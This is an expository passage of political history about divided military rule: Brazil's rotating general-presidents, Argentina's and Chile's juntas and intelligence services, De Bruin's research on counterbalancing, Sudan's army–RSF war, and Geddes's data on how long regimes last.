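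The law began partly as a way to remove particular generals. OACSI's *Possible Move to Force an Early Retirement of Gen Kruel* (March 1965), a US Army intelligence report, named four generals whom the bill would affect, three of them commanders of field armies. One was Amaury Kruel of the Second Army in São Paulo, a personal friend of Goulart who had abandoned him during the coup. Some people were trying to delay the law until 1967, but according to the report's one source, officers of the "revolutionary group" wanted it to apply at once so that "untrustworthy" officers would lose their influence. Kruel still commanded the Second Army well into 1966.

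Promotions were part of the same struggle. In November 1965, a few weeks after hard-line officers had nearly revolted, Walters (1965), the American military attaché, reported that Orlando Geisel, Ernesto's brother, had become a full general and director of personnel. Walters called him "completely a Castello Branco man" and thought some brigadiers the president had passed over might ask to retire.

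The law did not limit how long a general could serve as army minister, the most powerful post in the army, because a retired general could hold it. Orlando Geisel's four years in the top rank ran out in November 1969, only weeks after he became minister, yet he was still minister when his brother became president in 1974. The president could dismiss the minister, but a minister with enough support within the army could be hard to remove.

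The law also strengthened presidents. If an army has twelve four-star generals who each serve four years, three posts fall vacant every year, and a president with a five-year term fills fifteen. By the time he leaves, he has promoted everyone in the top rank. His successor has to work with these generals at first, which gives the outgoing camp some protection, but they all retire within four years.

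### Castelo Branco's extra year

After the new rulers purged Congress, it elected Castelo Branco on 11 April 1964 with 361 votes. He was to complete the five-year term that Jânio Quadros had won in 1960 and Goulart had taken over when Quadros resigned. That term was due to end in January 1966, but in July 1964 Congress extended Castelo Branco's mandate to 15 March 1967. Country Studies is therefore mistaken when it says that he refused to stay beyond Goulart's term.

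The regime therefore extended its first deadline within four months. Castelo Branco did not ask for a second extension, although the other camp had good reason to expect one, because a president who can get one extension from a compliant Congress can usually get another. In October 1965 he issued the Second Institutional Act, a decree that gave the president sweeping new powers but also barred Castelo Branco from standing in the next presidential election.

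Castelo Branco issued the act under pressure. He had allowed eleven states to elect governors on 3 October 1965, against the hard-liners' wishes, and opposition candidates won in Minas Gerais and in Guanabara, the state that contained the city of Rio de Janeiro. Three days later, young officers threatened to lead the Rio garrison in revolt. Costa e Silva, the army minister, calmed them by promising no return to the past. The act gave the hard-liners much of what they wanted, including an end to direct presidential elections.

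Costa e Silva was now the obvious candidate of the discontented officers. Castelo Branco and Ernesto Geisel, then head of the president's military staff, tried and failed to contain him or push him aside. Congress elected him president in October 1966 with the votes of the government party, while the opposition party abstained.

Castelo Branco had emergency powers, but he left office on the scheduled day and handed the presidency to Costa e Silva, whom he had not wanted as his successor. This is good evidence that the term limit held, but weaker evidence that the rule itself made him leave, because Costa e Silva had so much support among the troops that Castelo Branco might have struggled to stay even if he had tried.

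### The three ministers of 1969

A fixed term sets when a president should leave, but not what happens if he leaves early. In August 1969, a stroke disabled Costa e Silva about a year and a half before his term was due to end. Under the constitution, Vice-President Pedro Aleixo, a civilian politician, should have taken over.

Aleixo had refused to sign the Fifth Institutional Act of December 1968, which gave the president almost unlimited power to control Congress, suspend political rights and prosecute suspects without habeas corpus. The ministers of the army, navy and air force barred him from the presidency and governed as a junta for two months. Costa e Silva was still alive when they replaced him, and died in December 1969, not in October as Country Studies says.

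After the first weeks of the regime, this was the only time Brazil's three services jointly held supreme power. None of the three ministers tried to keep the presidency. Instead, the army held what Koonings calls a curious internal election, involving 113 generals of the two highest ranks. Steiner and Trubek (1971), two American law professors, wrote in *Brazil—All Power to the Generals* that all the candidates were generals and only generals could vote, for fear that junior officers were too radical. Country Studies describes a broader consultation among officers of all three services, but does not specify how much influence the navy and air force had.

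The generals chose Médici, a relatively unknown general who had run the national intelligence service, and Congress, which had no real freedom to refuse, ratified the choice. Restricting the vote to generals may have affected the result, because the hard-line nationalist Affonso de Albuquerque Lima had a following among younger officers and might well have won a wider vote. Médici received a new term, which ran to March 1974, rather than the remainder of Costa e Silva's.

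In 1969 the ministers broke the written rules by setting aside the constitutional successor as soon as he became inconvenient, and the generals invented a procedure to replace him. But the practice that no officer should keep the presidency survived, even though a strongman could have used the emergency to take power. Because the three ministers came from separate services, any one of them would have found it hard to take the office for himself, but the generals who expected to be consulted were probably a bigger obstacle.

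### The dismissal of General Frota

General Sylvio Frota was Geisel's army minister and a leading hard-liner. By 1977 he was presenting himself as the next president, much as Costa e Silva had done from the same ministry eleven years earlier. Geisel wanted Figueiredo to succeed him and dismissed Frota on 12 October 1977. Koonings calls the dismissal unprecedented under the regime. Frota summoned the four-star generals to Brasília, but Geisel's aides met them at the airport and took them to the president instead.

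Geisel stopped his army minister in a day, which Castelo Branco had been unable to do with his own. Geisel had prepared by replacing several regional commanders early in his term with officers he trusted, and by creating an electoral college in April 1977 that would approve the successor he selected.

The dismissal kept a minister from using the army to seize the succession, as a system of fixed terms requires. But it also let the outgoing president choose his own heir and left the hard-liners with very little hope of regaining the presidency, so q in the earlier calculation had fallen close to zero. If the hard-liners had been holding back mainly because they might get another turn, they should now have been ready to fight.

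After 1979, hard-liners responded to President Figueiredo's political opening with a series of bombings, and an incident in April 1981 confirmed that military personnel were directly involved. Figueiredo was too weak to punish them. In 1984 the army minister, Walter Pires, and the intelligence chief, Octávio Medeiros, favoured another military intervention to stop the opposition candidate from winning the presidency. According to Koonings, the idea failed partly because senior officers who wanted to keep to the law resisted it.

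Amorim Neto and Acácio's argument seems to explain the regime's first ten years better than its last ten. Until 1974, each camp could reasonably expect to get the presidency back. After that, the moderates kept it mainly because they controlled appointments and most of the senior commands.

### Strong presidents and chosen heirs

One objection to fixed terms is that they did almost nothing to restrain a president while he was in office. Unlike Argentina's presidents after 1976, Médici had no junta above him, and no colleague could formally veto his use of the Fifth Institutional Act. His term was the most violent period of the regime, and the fact that it would end in 1974 did not protect the people whom the security forces tortured before then.

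In return, a fixed term makes a breach obvious to everyone. Officers can disagree for years about whether a president has gathered too much power, but they cannot easily dispute that 15 March has passed. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, a comparative study of constitutions, similarly argues that term limits are relatively easy to enforce because they are clear, and that leaders obey them more often than a few famous violations suggest.

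Another objection is that a president who can pick his successor may keep his power through a friend. The sources disagree about how often presidents chose their successors. Castro writes that only Geisel managed to do so. Koonings thinks that Médici also did, and compares him to the Mexican presidents of the time, who personally chose the next candidate. Médici did support Geisel early. But Orlando Geisel, as army minister, and Figueiredo, as head of Médici's military staff, worked to remove the alternatives, so it is hard to say how free Médici's choice was.

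Médici did not keep his power through Geisel, whom he chose from the other camp. Geisel brought back advisers the hard-liners distrusted and began to loosen the regime's controls. Two of the four handovers between generals moved the presidency from one camp to the other. Once in office, a new president controlled promotions and ministries and owed little to his predecessor.

Médici's departure is a harder test of the fixed term than Castelo Branco's. The economy was booming, the army had defeated the armed left, and nobody in the regime seriously challenged him. Many people urged him to accept an extension, if only to keep Albuquerque Lima from becoming a candidate, but he refused. His refusal alone doesn't prove that the rule worked, but by then the officers had seen two presidents leave office, and a president who stayed would have disappointed every general who hoped to be next.

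### Rotation within one service

The navy and air force never supplied a president. The closest either came was the vice-presidency, which Admiral Augusto Rademaker, the navy's member of the 1969 junta, held under Médici. Brazil's arrangement failed as a way to share power among the services, and nothing in it would have protected the navy and air force from a united army.

The army's monopoly on the presidency may also help explain why rotation worked in Brazil and not elsewhere. In Argentina and Chile, where plans to take turns failed, the army would have had to hand the top office to a smaller service. In Brazil the next president was always another army general, so the army gave up nothing when a president left, and its senior generals gained a chance at the job. The retirement law made them less patient, since a general had only four years in the top rank and could not wait through someone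 else's second term.

Rotation among generals also eases a problem with term limits. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out only for a time, because they can hope to return. A permanent ban creates what they call an "end game" problem, in which a president has overwhelming reasons to stay and will try extraordinary means to do so. No Brazilian general returned to the presidency, but a general's camp could return to power after losing it. The moderates lost the presidency in 1967 and recovered it in 1974.

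*The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes how elected presidents in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua recently got around term limits through court cases that rested on human rights arguments. A Brazilian general-president would hardly have needed such arguments, because he could have decreed a longer term or asked Congress for one, as the regime did in 1964. But other generals would have lost their turn, and they commanded the troops he would have needed to stay in office.

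## Separate commands over troops and intelligence services

Argentina's navy and air force held seats in the junta and controlled ministries and provinces. But the army had more than 60 percent of the country's military personnel, and when it wanted General Bignone as president in June 1982, the other two services could not stop it. An officer with a share in government can object to a decision, but if his colleagues ignore him, his power to block it depends on the forces he commands.

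Argentina's officers had already seen how such a contest might go. In April 1963 much of the navy rebelled against the army faction that Onganía led, and the rebels inflicted losses on the army but could not win. Naval aircraft bombed a tank regiment at Magdalena, and the regiment's tanks then overran the aircraft's base at Punta Indio.

Counterbalancing, or keeping forces under separate commands, is an attempt to deter coups by making them riskier. Plotters in the army could have to win over commanders in other forces whom they rarely meet, and each approach risks exposing them. The other forces might also fight the coup, because they expect to lose their budgets and independence under the new rulers. The plotters can promise to leave a rival force alone, but once in power they have good reason to disband it.

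A rough calculation shows when a rival force should fight. Let V be the value of its present position and k the share of V that it expects to keep if the coup succeeds. Its chance of stopping the coup is r, and F is the cost of fighting. If it fights and loses, it keeps nothing. Fighting pays when

rV − F > kV, that is, when k < r − F/V.

If r is 0.6 and F is a fifth of V, the force should fight whenever it expects to keep less than 40 percent of what it has. Plotters can avoid the fight by offering to let it keep more than that, provided it believes them. A strong force is easier to convince, because it can punish the new rulers if they break the bargain. Plotters therefore have reason to recruit a counterweight that is strong enough to stop a coup.

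### De Bruin's evidence on coups

The best-known statistical work on counterbalancing is by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she studied whether officers attempt a coup separately from whether the attempt succeeds. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new security force.

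Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), uses a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about the book, De Bruin (2021) says she compiled the dataset from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press stories and other sources. For each force, she recorded who supervised it, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. This let her exclude forces that existed on paper but could not have resisted the army. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power anyway, whereas many earlier studies looked mainly at those who survived.

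The statistical link between counterbalancing and failed coups does not explain why the coups failed, so De Bruin examined twelve failed and four successful coup attempts in detail. According to Emily VanMeter's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the threat of resistance mattered much more in these cases than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. The failures included coups in Panama under Manuel Noriega, in Kenya under Daniel arap Moi and in Morocco under King Hassan II. De Bruin also checked whether military strength could explain the pattern, and found that it was only weakly correlated with both counterbalancing and coup success.

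The prospect of resistance deters fewer plotters than one might expect. One explanation is that soldiers resent a rival force that takes money and prestige from them, and may decide to attempt a coup before it grows. De Bruin's data fit this explanation, but she acknowledges that they also fit another. Rulers who already fear a coup are more likely to create new forces, so the risk of a coup may cause counterbalancing rather than the other way round.

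The kind of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but De Bruin found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her four closest case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita of Mali relied on a militia, and the army overthrew him in 1968. But the army and police overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 after he had built up a presidential guard, a kind of force that the statistics did not link to a significantly higher risk.

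The two effects have to be multiplied to see whether counterbalancing makes a ruler safer:

yearly risk of falling to a coup = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds

The figures below are invented, except that the success rate without a counterweight is close to the historical average of nearly half.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Yearly risk of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
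| No counterweight | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| First year of a new force | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Later years | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |

In this example the ruler gains nothing in the first year and is safer afterwards. If the new force had raised the chance of an attempt to 12 percent, he would have been in more danger at first than if he had done nothing. This may partly explain why counterbalancing is not more common.

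Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg who reviewed De Bruin's book, writes that his own research left him doubtful that counterbalancing prevents coups. He would like to see whether De Bruin's result on coup success holds with other measures of success. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated precautions give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high. Neither contradicts De Bruin's finding on coup attempts, but the finding on coup success would benefit from more tests.

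Her findings apply to juntas only by analogy. The forces she counts as counterweights protect a ruler from outside the regular military chain of command. In a junta, the navy and air force are regular services, and each commander could plot a coup or help defend against one. Her finding about resistance probably carries over best, since an admiral has the same reason as a guard commander to fear a government run by army officers alone.

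### When a failed coup becomes a war

A coup that meets no resistance can end in a few hours. De Bruin (2019) notes in *Will there be blood?* that slightly more than half of coup attempts involve no deaths. Counterbalancing works by making some soldiers willing to shoot, which raises the risk of deaths.

De Bruin finds that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. Her book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In 1963 the armed forces removed the elected president, Juan Bosch, without bloodshed. In 1965 officers who wanted Bosch back overthrew the government that had replaced him, and other units fought them in the capital.

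A ruler may accept this danger because losing power often means prison or death. The rest of the population gains less from the arrangement and may prefer a quick change of dictators to a war that keeps the present one in office, but it has no say in how he organises his security forces.

### Argentina's repression zones

Argentina's junta held the supreme command of the armed forces as a body, so on paper its three members were equal in military matters too. In practice, the army had the leading role in the repression. In October 1975, five months before the coup, the elected government's defence council had given the army primary responsibility for fighting the guerrillas throughout the country. The army divided the country into zones that followed the boundaries of its own corps, and then into subzones and smaller areas. The commanders who took power in 1976 kept these divisions. Canelo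 writes that "joint forces" of the army operated in the zones, while the navy and air force "supported" them with detachments.

The zones Canelo describes favored the army, although she presents them as one more thing that the services divided three ways. The navy's vote in the junta counted as much as the army's, but in most of the country an army general decided whom to arrest. In Córdoba province, for example, a naval officer worked in a zone that General Luciano Benjamín Menéndez, commander of the Third Army Corps, ran from his headquarters.

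The smaller services did get some territory. The air force controlled a few districts west of Buenos Aires and ran a secret prison there, in a house known as Mansión Seré. The navy had its bases on the coast and, far more important politically, the Navy Mechanics School (Escuela de Mecánica de la Armada, or ESMA) in the north of the capital. A naval task force held prisoners in the officers' quarters. The navy imprisoned about 5,000 people at the school and killed most of them, many by drugging them and throwing them from aircraft into the sea.

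ESMA gave Admiral Massera armed men in the capital who took orders from nobody in the army, which his ministries could not give him. He used them for his own ends as well as the regime's. His officers forced some prisoners to write press summaries and political analyses for his planned career as a civilian leader. In December 1978 kidnappers seized Elena Holmberg, an Argentine diplomat who had served in Paris and was said to know of Massera's secret contacts there. Her body was found in a river some weeks later, and suspicion fell on the navy's task force. If that suspicion was right, the navy had used its separate force in the rivalry inside the government.

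The federal court that tried the former commanders in 1985 also treated the services as separate forces. The prosecutors wanted the members of each junta held jointly responsible for the crimes committed during its time in office. The judges decided instead that each commander had directed his own service, and they held him responsible for what that service had done. Videla and Massera received life sentences, while Brigadier Orlando Agosti, the air force's member of the same junta, received four and a half years. The judgment was about criminal guilt rather than political power, but the court's view of who gave the orders deserves weight because it had heard more than 800 witnesses.

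Argentina had some counterbalancing, mainly between the army and the navy. It kept the navy independent and may have made army officers more hesitant to force Massera out. It did little for the air force, and it did not help the army's commander control his own generals, some of whom ran their zones almost as private domains. The force that could stop a corps commander was another army corps, rather than the navy or the air force. In September 1979 Menéndez, a corps commander, rebelled in Córdoba after the government released Jacobo Timerman, a newspaper editor, from detention. Troops loyal to Viola, then the army's commander, surrounded him and he surrendered without a fight.

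### Chile's DINA

An intelligence service has far fewer troops than an army, but it can upset a balance of power based on troop strength. Commanders can resist a colleague only if they learn what he is planning and can talk to one another without his knowledge. A president who controls a secret police force can eavesdrop on the commanders and intimidate the officers whose help they would need to resist him.

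The decree-law that created Chile's Directorate of National Intelligence (DINA) in June 1974 placed it directly under the junta. DINA was to draw its staff from all the services and collect the information the government needed for national security. Three articles that the government left out of the published text gave it further powers, including the power to make arrests and search buildings. Its director, the army colonel Manuel Contreras, briefed Pinochet most mornings. Chile's National Commission on Truth and Reconciliation, set up by the first president elected after the dictatorship, concluded in its 1991 report that DINA in practice answered only to Pinochet.

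All four commanders had signed the decree-law that created DINA, and abolishing it or putting it under someone else required a new decree-law, which also had to be unanimous. Pinochet could refuse to sign, so he could keep control of DINA for as long as he wanted. DINA also operated through secret orders, which the other commanders were not asked to sign.

The other services could still refuse to help. General Leigh withdrew air force personnel from DINA, and air force intelligence led a separate group, the Joint Command, with some members from the navy and the police. From 1975 to 1976 the Joint Command competed with DINA in hunting down the Communist Party, and it held the people it caught in a second set of secret prisons. The air force probably kept some independence through this rivalry, since it did not have to rely on Contreras for information.

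Foreign pressure did more to end DINA than the junta's rules did. In September 1976 its agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister, with a car bomb in Washington, and the American investigation led to Contreras. Pinochet dissolved DINA in August 1977 and replaced it with the National Information Centre, under the interior ministry. He soon removed Contreras from the new agency.

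It is hard to say how much of Pinochet's power came from DINA. He rose above the other commanders during its most active years, from 1974 to 1977. But DINA had been gone for almost a year when the junta removed Leigh, and Pinochet failed to win control of lawmaking even while DINA was at its strongest. A secret police force could watch an admiral but not easily replace him, because his officers took their orders from the navy.

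### Brazil's SNI

Brazil's National Information Service (SNI) worked differently. Castelo Branco's government created it by law in June 1964, two months after he became president, and made it responsible to the president alone. Its head had the rank of minister. General Golbery do Couto e Silva, who designed the service and was its first head, placed it at the centre of a network with offices in the civilian ministries and state companies. It reported on politicians, officials and other officers, and it vetted people for public posts.

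Two of the four generals who became president of Brazil after the SNI was created had led the agency. Médici ran it from 1967 to 1969 and Figueiredo from 1974 to 1978. General Octávio Medeiros, who headed it under Figueiredo, hoped to succeed him as president.

The post helped an ambitious general because he saw the president often and knew what the government knew about his rivals. But the SNI did not choose Médici or Figueiredo as president. Médici had already left the service to command the Third Army in the south when the generals picked him in 1969. Figueiredo owed his nomination to Geisel, who promoted him to four-star general ahead of more senior men. Geisel may well have trusted him because of his work in the SNI, so the service mattered as a place where a general could win a president's confidence.

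Neither man used the SNI to stay in power beyond his term. One reason is that the SNI had no monopoly on information or force. The army, navy and air force each had their own intelligence centre, and the army's centre reported to the army minister. General Frota therefore had his own source of information and an organisation sympathetic to his candidacy when he was preparing it. Joint detachments under the regional army commanders carried out most of the arrests and torture in the cities. A president who wanted to use intelligence against the army had to rely on the SNI, which collected files but commanded few armed men.

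That division did more to protect the handovers than to keep the government in control of its own agents. In April 1981, a bomb exploded in an army intelligence team's car outside a concert at the Riocentro convention centre, killing a sergeant. The army's inquiry blamed the left. Figueiredo accepted this finding, although he had come from the intelligence services and few people believed it. Golbery, who is widely quoted as calling the SNI a monster he had created, left the government that August.

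### The Falklands and the cost in war

Services separate enough to resist one another may also struggle to fight together. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that counterbalancing degrades a state's military capabilities by redirecting resources. A presidential guard, for example, takes equipment and good officers that the army could use at the front. In Argentina, the problem had more to do with command.

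In December 1982 Argentina's last junta appointed a commission to establish who was responsible for the defeat in the Falklands. Like the junta, the commission was divided equally among the three services, with two retired officers from each. The commission, chaired by General Benjamín Rattenbach, delivered its report in September 1983. The junta kept the text secret, but a magazine published much of it within weeks, and the government declassified it in 2012.

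The Rattenbach report found that the commanders had planned to take the islands and then negotiate. They had no adequate plan for defending the islands if Britain sent a fleet. The planners had been preparing for a landing no earlier than mid-May, but the junta brought it forward to 2 April. Many of the conscripts the junta then sent to the islands had only just begun their training.

The commission was especially critical of the lack of joint command. Argentina had a joint staff, but it could only advise the commanders, not give orders to the services. In April the junta put Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo in charge of a South Atlantic theatre of operations. His command covered the whole campaign in principle, but the air force kept the aircraft that attacked British ships from the mainland under a separate command. After a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano on 2 May, the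 navy withdrew its main warships to coastal waters for the rest of the war, although naval pilots kept flying from land. The services set up a joint operations centre on the mainland only in late May, after British troops had landed on the islands.

Peacetime agreements between the services made matters worse. The navy had claimed the task of attacking ships, so most air force pilots had never trained for it. They hit many British ships, but a good number of their bombs failed to explode, partly because the pilots dropped them too low for the fuses to arm.

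Each of these failures was partly political. A joint commander with authority over every ship, aircraft and regiment would have been more powerful than any member of the junta, and the commanders had spent six years making sure no such officer existed. A civilian president or prime minister can appoint a joint commander for a war and dismiss him afterwards. Argentina's junta had no one above it to do this, and any officer it chose would have belonged to one of the three services and worried the other two.

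The division of power was not the only cause of the defeat. Argentina's services had also cooperated badly under elected governments. Britain had nuclear-powered submarines and a professional army, while the Argentine army kept some of its best cold-weather troops on the border with Chile in case of a second war. The commission's members also had a reason to emphasise poor coordination, because doing so spread the blame among all three services. But they also named individual officers, including all three members of the junta, and recommended that those officers face military justice.

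The same evidence makes it doubtful that a united command would have avoided the war. All three services agreed to the landing, and a single ruler with Galtieri's wish for a popular success could have ordered it sooner. Separate commands did, however, make the war harder to fight.

### Sudan's two armies

The danger of civil war is clearest in Sudan, where Omar al-Bashir built up rival forces for most of his thirty years in power. According to IRSEM, a research institute of the French armed forces ministry, Sudan's leaders created parallel security institutions from 1989 onwards that were independent of the army and whose main task was to defend the regime. The strongest by the end of Bashir's rule was the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force he formed in 2013 from militias in the western region of Darfur. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded it.

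The RSF also gained its own income. According to The Conversation's *Sudan armed forces are on a path to self-destruction*, the RSF took part in the war in Yemen at Bashir's invitation and captured much of Sudan's gold trade. A counterweight has a strong reason to defend the ruler when it depends on him for its pay, but Hemedti's force depended on Bashir less every year.

In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army, the intelligence service and the RSF removed Bashir together. Thirty years of counterbalancing had not saved him, because the rival forces had no reason to defend him. By the earlier calculation, Hemedti could expect to keep everything he had, and he also became deputy head of the new military council under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army.

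For a time the rivalry had a benefit. Kurtz (2024), in *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir*, argues that competition within the security sector allowed officers and civilians to share power in government, since neither general could rule alone and each looked for civilian allies. In October 2021 the army and the RSF overthrew the civilian part of that government, which left two commanders with separate armies and no third party sharing power with them.

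GIGA, a German research institute, points out that Burhan formally commanded both of Sudan's forces, as head of the Sovereignty Council and of the armed forces. As with Argentina's equal seats, the legal position was a poor guide to whom the soldiers would obey.

Civilian politicians and foreign mediators wanted to end the division by merging the RSF into the army. RUSI's *‘Eating Their Young’* reports that Hemedti demanded ten years for this, while Burhan offered two. Hemedti also wanted the army to dismiss 800 of its officers. Both sides were recruiting heavily in Darfur, and each leader had some reason to fight sooner rather than later. A merger would have taken away the troops that gave Hemedti his bargaining power, and Burhan could not convincingly promise to respect his position afterwards. Burhan could expect a ten-year delay to leave him with a richer and stronger rival.

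Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. Bolte describes an RSF assault on the army and counts more than 400 dead in the first eleven days. Matthews (2023), in *Sudan’s Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, reads the events as a failed coup by Burhan's former deputy that turned into a civil war. On that reading, Sudan closely fits De Bruin's warning about escalation. Bashir had built the RSF to stop the army, and it was strong enough to avoid a quick defeat but not to replace the army.

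The war has lasted more than three and a half years. In 2025 the army recovered Khartoum, and that October the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. By July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan's Peace Process Is Negotiating a War That No Longer Exists* (2026), the army held much of the north, east and centre, and the fighting had moved towards Darfur, Kordofan and Blue Nile. More than two million people had returned to the capital, but drones were striking areas that had once seemed safe.

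Sudan peace talks in Geneva ended on 21 October 2026 without a ceasefire. The Rio Times' *Sudan Peace Talks in Geneva End Without Deal* (2026) cites United Nations figures of 306 deaths from drones in three weeks and 20 million people facing acute hunger. Ncube's *Sudan Peace Envoy Awaits Paramilitary Talks* (2026) reported that in early November the UN envoy was still waiting for talks with the political bloc allied to the RSF and hoped to hold them before Christmas.

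In the first half of November the army and its allies took more than 30 towns and villages in North and West Kordofan and came close to En Nahud, an important city held by the RSF. Al-Ghwell (2026), in *En Nahud and the beginning of the end of Sudan's war*, thinks its capture could mark a turning point, but this is a columnist's forecast, and the war has reversed several times. The allies include a joint force of former rebel movements from Darfur. If the army wins with their help, it will again share the country with armed partners who have their own commanders, and it will have to decide whether to merge, pay or fight them.

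## How long divided military rule has lasted

Argentina's division of power at the top lasted a little over six years. Chile's lasted more than sixteen, if Barros is right that the other commanders had a real veto. In Brazil, no general after Castelo Branco stayed in the presidency beyond his original term. But all three regimes governed for more than seven years, so they may make divided rule seem more durable than it usually is. Four other Latin American cases from the same decades turned out very differently.

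| Country | What the officers divided | Rule | How long the division lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, from October 1968 | Ministries and seats in a three-man junta | Each service filled its own ministries | Less than six years | The president forced out the navy's chief |
| Uruguay, from June 1973 | Major decisions | A council of all the generals and admirals decided together | Nearly twelve years | Negotiated return to elected government |
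| Ecuador, from January 1976 | The presidency itself | The three service commanders governed jointly | Three years and seven months | An elected president took over |
| Guatemala, from March 1982 | The presidency, among three army officers | The three governed jointly | 78 days | The head of the junta dissolved it |

### Peru, Uruguay, Ecuador and Guatemala

General Juan Velasco Alvarado led the coup that overthrew Peru's elected president on 3 October 1968. The heads of the army, navy and air force formed a Revolutionary Junta and made Velasco president. Each ran his own service's ministry. Of the other ministries, housing and industry usually went to an admiral, health and labour to an air force general, and most of the rest to the army.

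Velasco retired from active service a few months later. *Military Rule*, a research review by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), describes retiring as a way for a leader to reassure other officers, because he then has less control over their careers. But Velasco also had a staff of loyal army colonels, the Presidential Advisory Committee, which reviewed draft laws before the cabinet saw them.

The navy supported some of Velasco's reforms and resisted others. Its minister and commander, Vice-Admiral Luis Vargas Caballero, publicly defended press freedom in May 1974, and Velasco forced him out. Two months later the government took over Lima's main newspapers. *A Decade of Military Policymaking in Peru* argues that Velasco used an image of united armed forces to push through reforms that had little support. If so, an admiral's public disagreement over the press threatened his other reforms too.

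The navy's share of the ministries had not protected its own commander, but the army could still remove President Velasco. As with Galtieri in Argentina, the effective check on the president came from his own service. Peruvian generals retired on a fixed schedule, and the most senior one left normally became army commander, war minister and prime minister. In February 1975 those posts went to General Francisco Morales Bermúdez. That August, with the regional commanders' support, he announced from the southern city of Tacna that Velasco was no longer president. Velasco, who had been seriously ill since 1973, did not fight. Archontology's *Peru*, a list of heads of state, dates Morales Bermúdez's presidency from 30 August 1975 to 28 July 1980, when an elected president succeeded him.

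Uruguay's officers governed for years through civilians. The elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, dissolved parliament in June 1973 with the armed forces' support and stayed in office. A council of all the generals and admirals, more than twenty men, made the main decisions. They removed Bordaberry in June 1976, after he proposed to abolish political parties for good, and replaced him with other civilians.

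Under military rule in Uruguay, no officer held the presidency until September 1981, when the council gave it to Gregorio Álvarez, a retired general who had commanded the army. Álvarez probably hoped to stay on, but voters had already rejected the military's draft constitution in November 1980, and in 1984 the service commanders negotiated elections with the politicians. The council's size may have helped prevent one man from taking control. Pinochet needed two signatures to remove General Leigh, while a Uruguayan president would have had to win over or replace a dozen officers to remove a rival.

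General Guillermo Rodríguez Lara ruled Ecuador from 1972 until January 1976, when the commanders of the three services eased him out, four months after a failed army revolt against him. They took over the presidency as a Supreme Council of Government, chaired by the navy's commander, Vice-Admiral Alfredo Poveda. In Argentina, Chile and Brazil, the army never let another service hold the presidency for a full term.

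The council promised from the start to return power to civilians. The transition was slow, with nine months between the two rounds of the presidential election, but the council handed over power in August 1979. The promise helps to explain why the arrangement held. An officer who pushed his colleagues aside would have gained little, because the government was about to leave office.

Junior officers seized power in Guatemala on 23 March 1982 and invited a retired general, Efraín Ríos Montt, to lead a junta with General Horacio Maldonado Schaad and Colonel Francisco Gordillo. On 9 June Ríos Montt dismissed both men and declared himself president. Like him, they came from the army, and neither had a separate service that would follow his orders over the president's.

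Ríos Montt did not last long either. His defence minister, General Óscar Mejía Víctores, overthrew him in August 1983, partly because senior officers resented the influence of the young officers who had brought him to power. The army stayed in government until an elected president took office in January 1986.

### Average lifetimes of military, personalist and party regimes

The best-known figures on how long dictatorships last come from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who sorted 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries by who controlled policy and appointments (*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, 1999). In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. In a personalist regime, access to office depends mostly on one leader, who may be an officer. In a single-party regime, a party controls both office and policy.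 Her military group therefore roughly matches collegial rule, and strongmen belong in the personalist group.

The sample covers regimes that existed in 1946 or began later, in countries with at least a million people that became independent before 1990. It leaves out monarchies and any regime that lasted less than three years.

| Type of regime | Average length, for regimes that had ended | Share still in power in 1998 | Average share that fell in a five-year period |
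|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years (31 regimes) | 11% | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years (43 regimes) | 16% | 20% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years (17 regimes) | 50% | 8% |

Geddes attributes the difference to what officers want. She argues that most care more about keeping the armed forces united than about governing, and that the worst outcome for them is a fight between two parts of the army. She models this as a game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would rather govern. In each cell, the first number is the majority's payoff and the second is the minority's.

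| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority intervenes** | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| **Majority stays in barracks** | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Both groups do best when they act together. If they govern together, neither gains by leaving on its own, and if both are in the barracks, neither gains by seizing power on its own. Moving from government to the barracks lowers the minority's payoff by only one point if both groups move together. So when a quarrel starts to split the officers, they lose little by leaving office together, and they avoid the outcomes in which the groups act separately.

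In her game for party officials, by contrast, the majority gets 10 and its rivals 8 while both hold office, and each gets nothing if both lose it. Both therefore have good reason to settle their quarrels and stay. Followers of a personalist ruler are in a similar position, except that those who fall out with him may face prison, exile or death.

Her economic figures fit this explanation. Income per person grew by an average of 0.4 percent in the year before a military regime fell, but shrank by about 4 percent in the year before a single-party regime fell. Officers seem to have left power when the economy was mildly disappointing, while party leaders held on until it was close to disaster.

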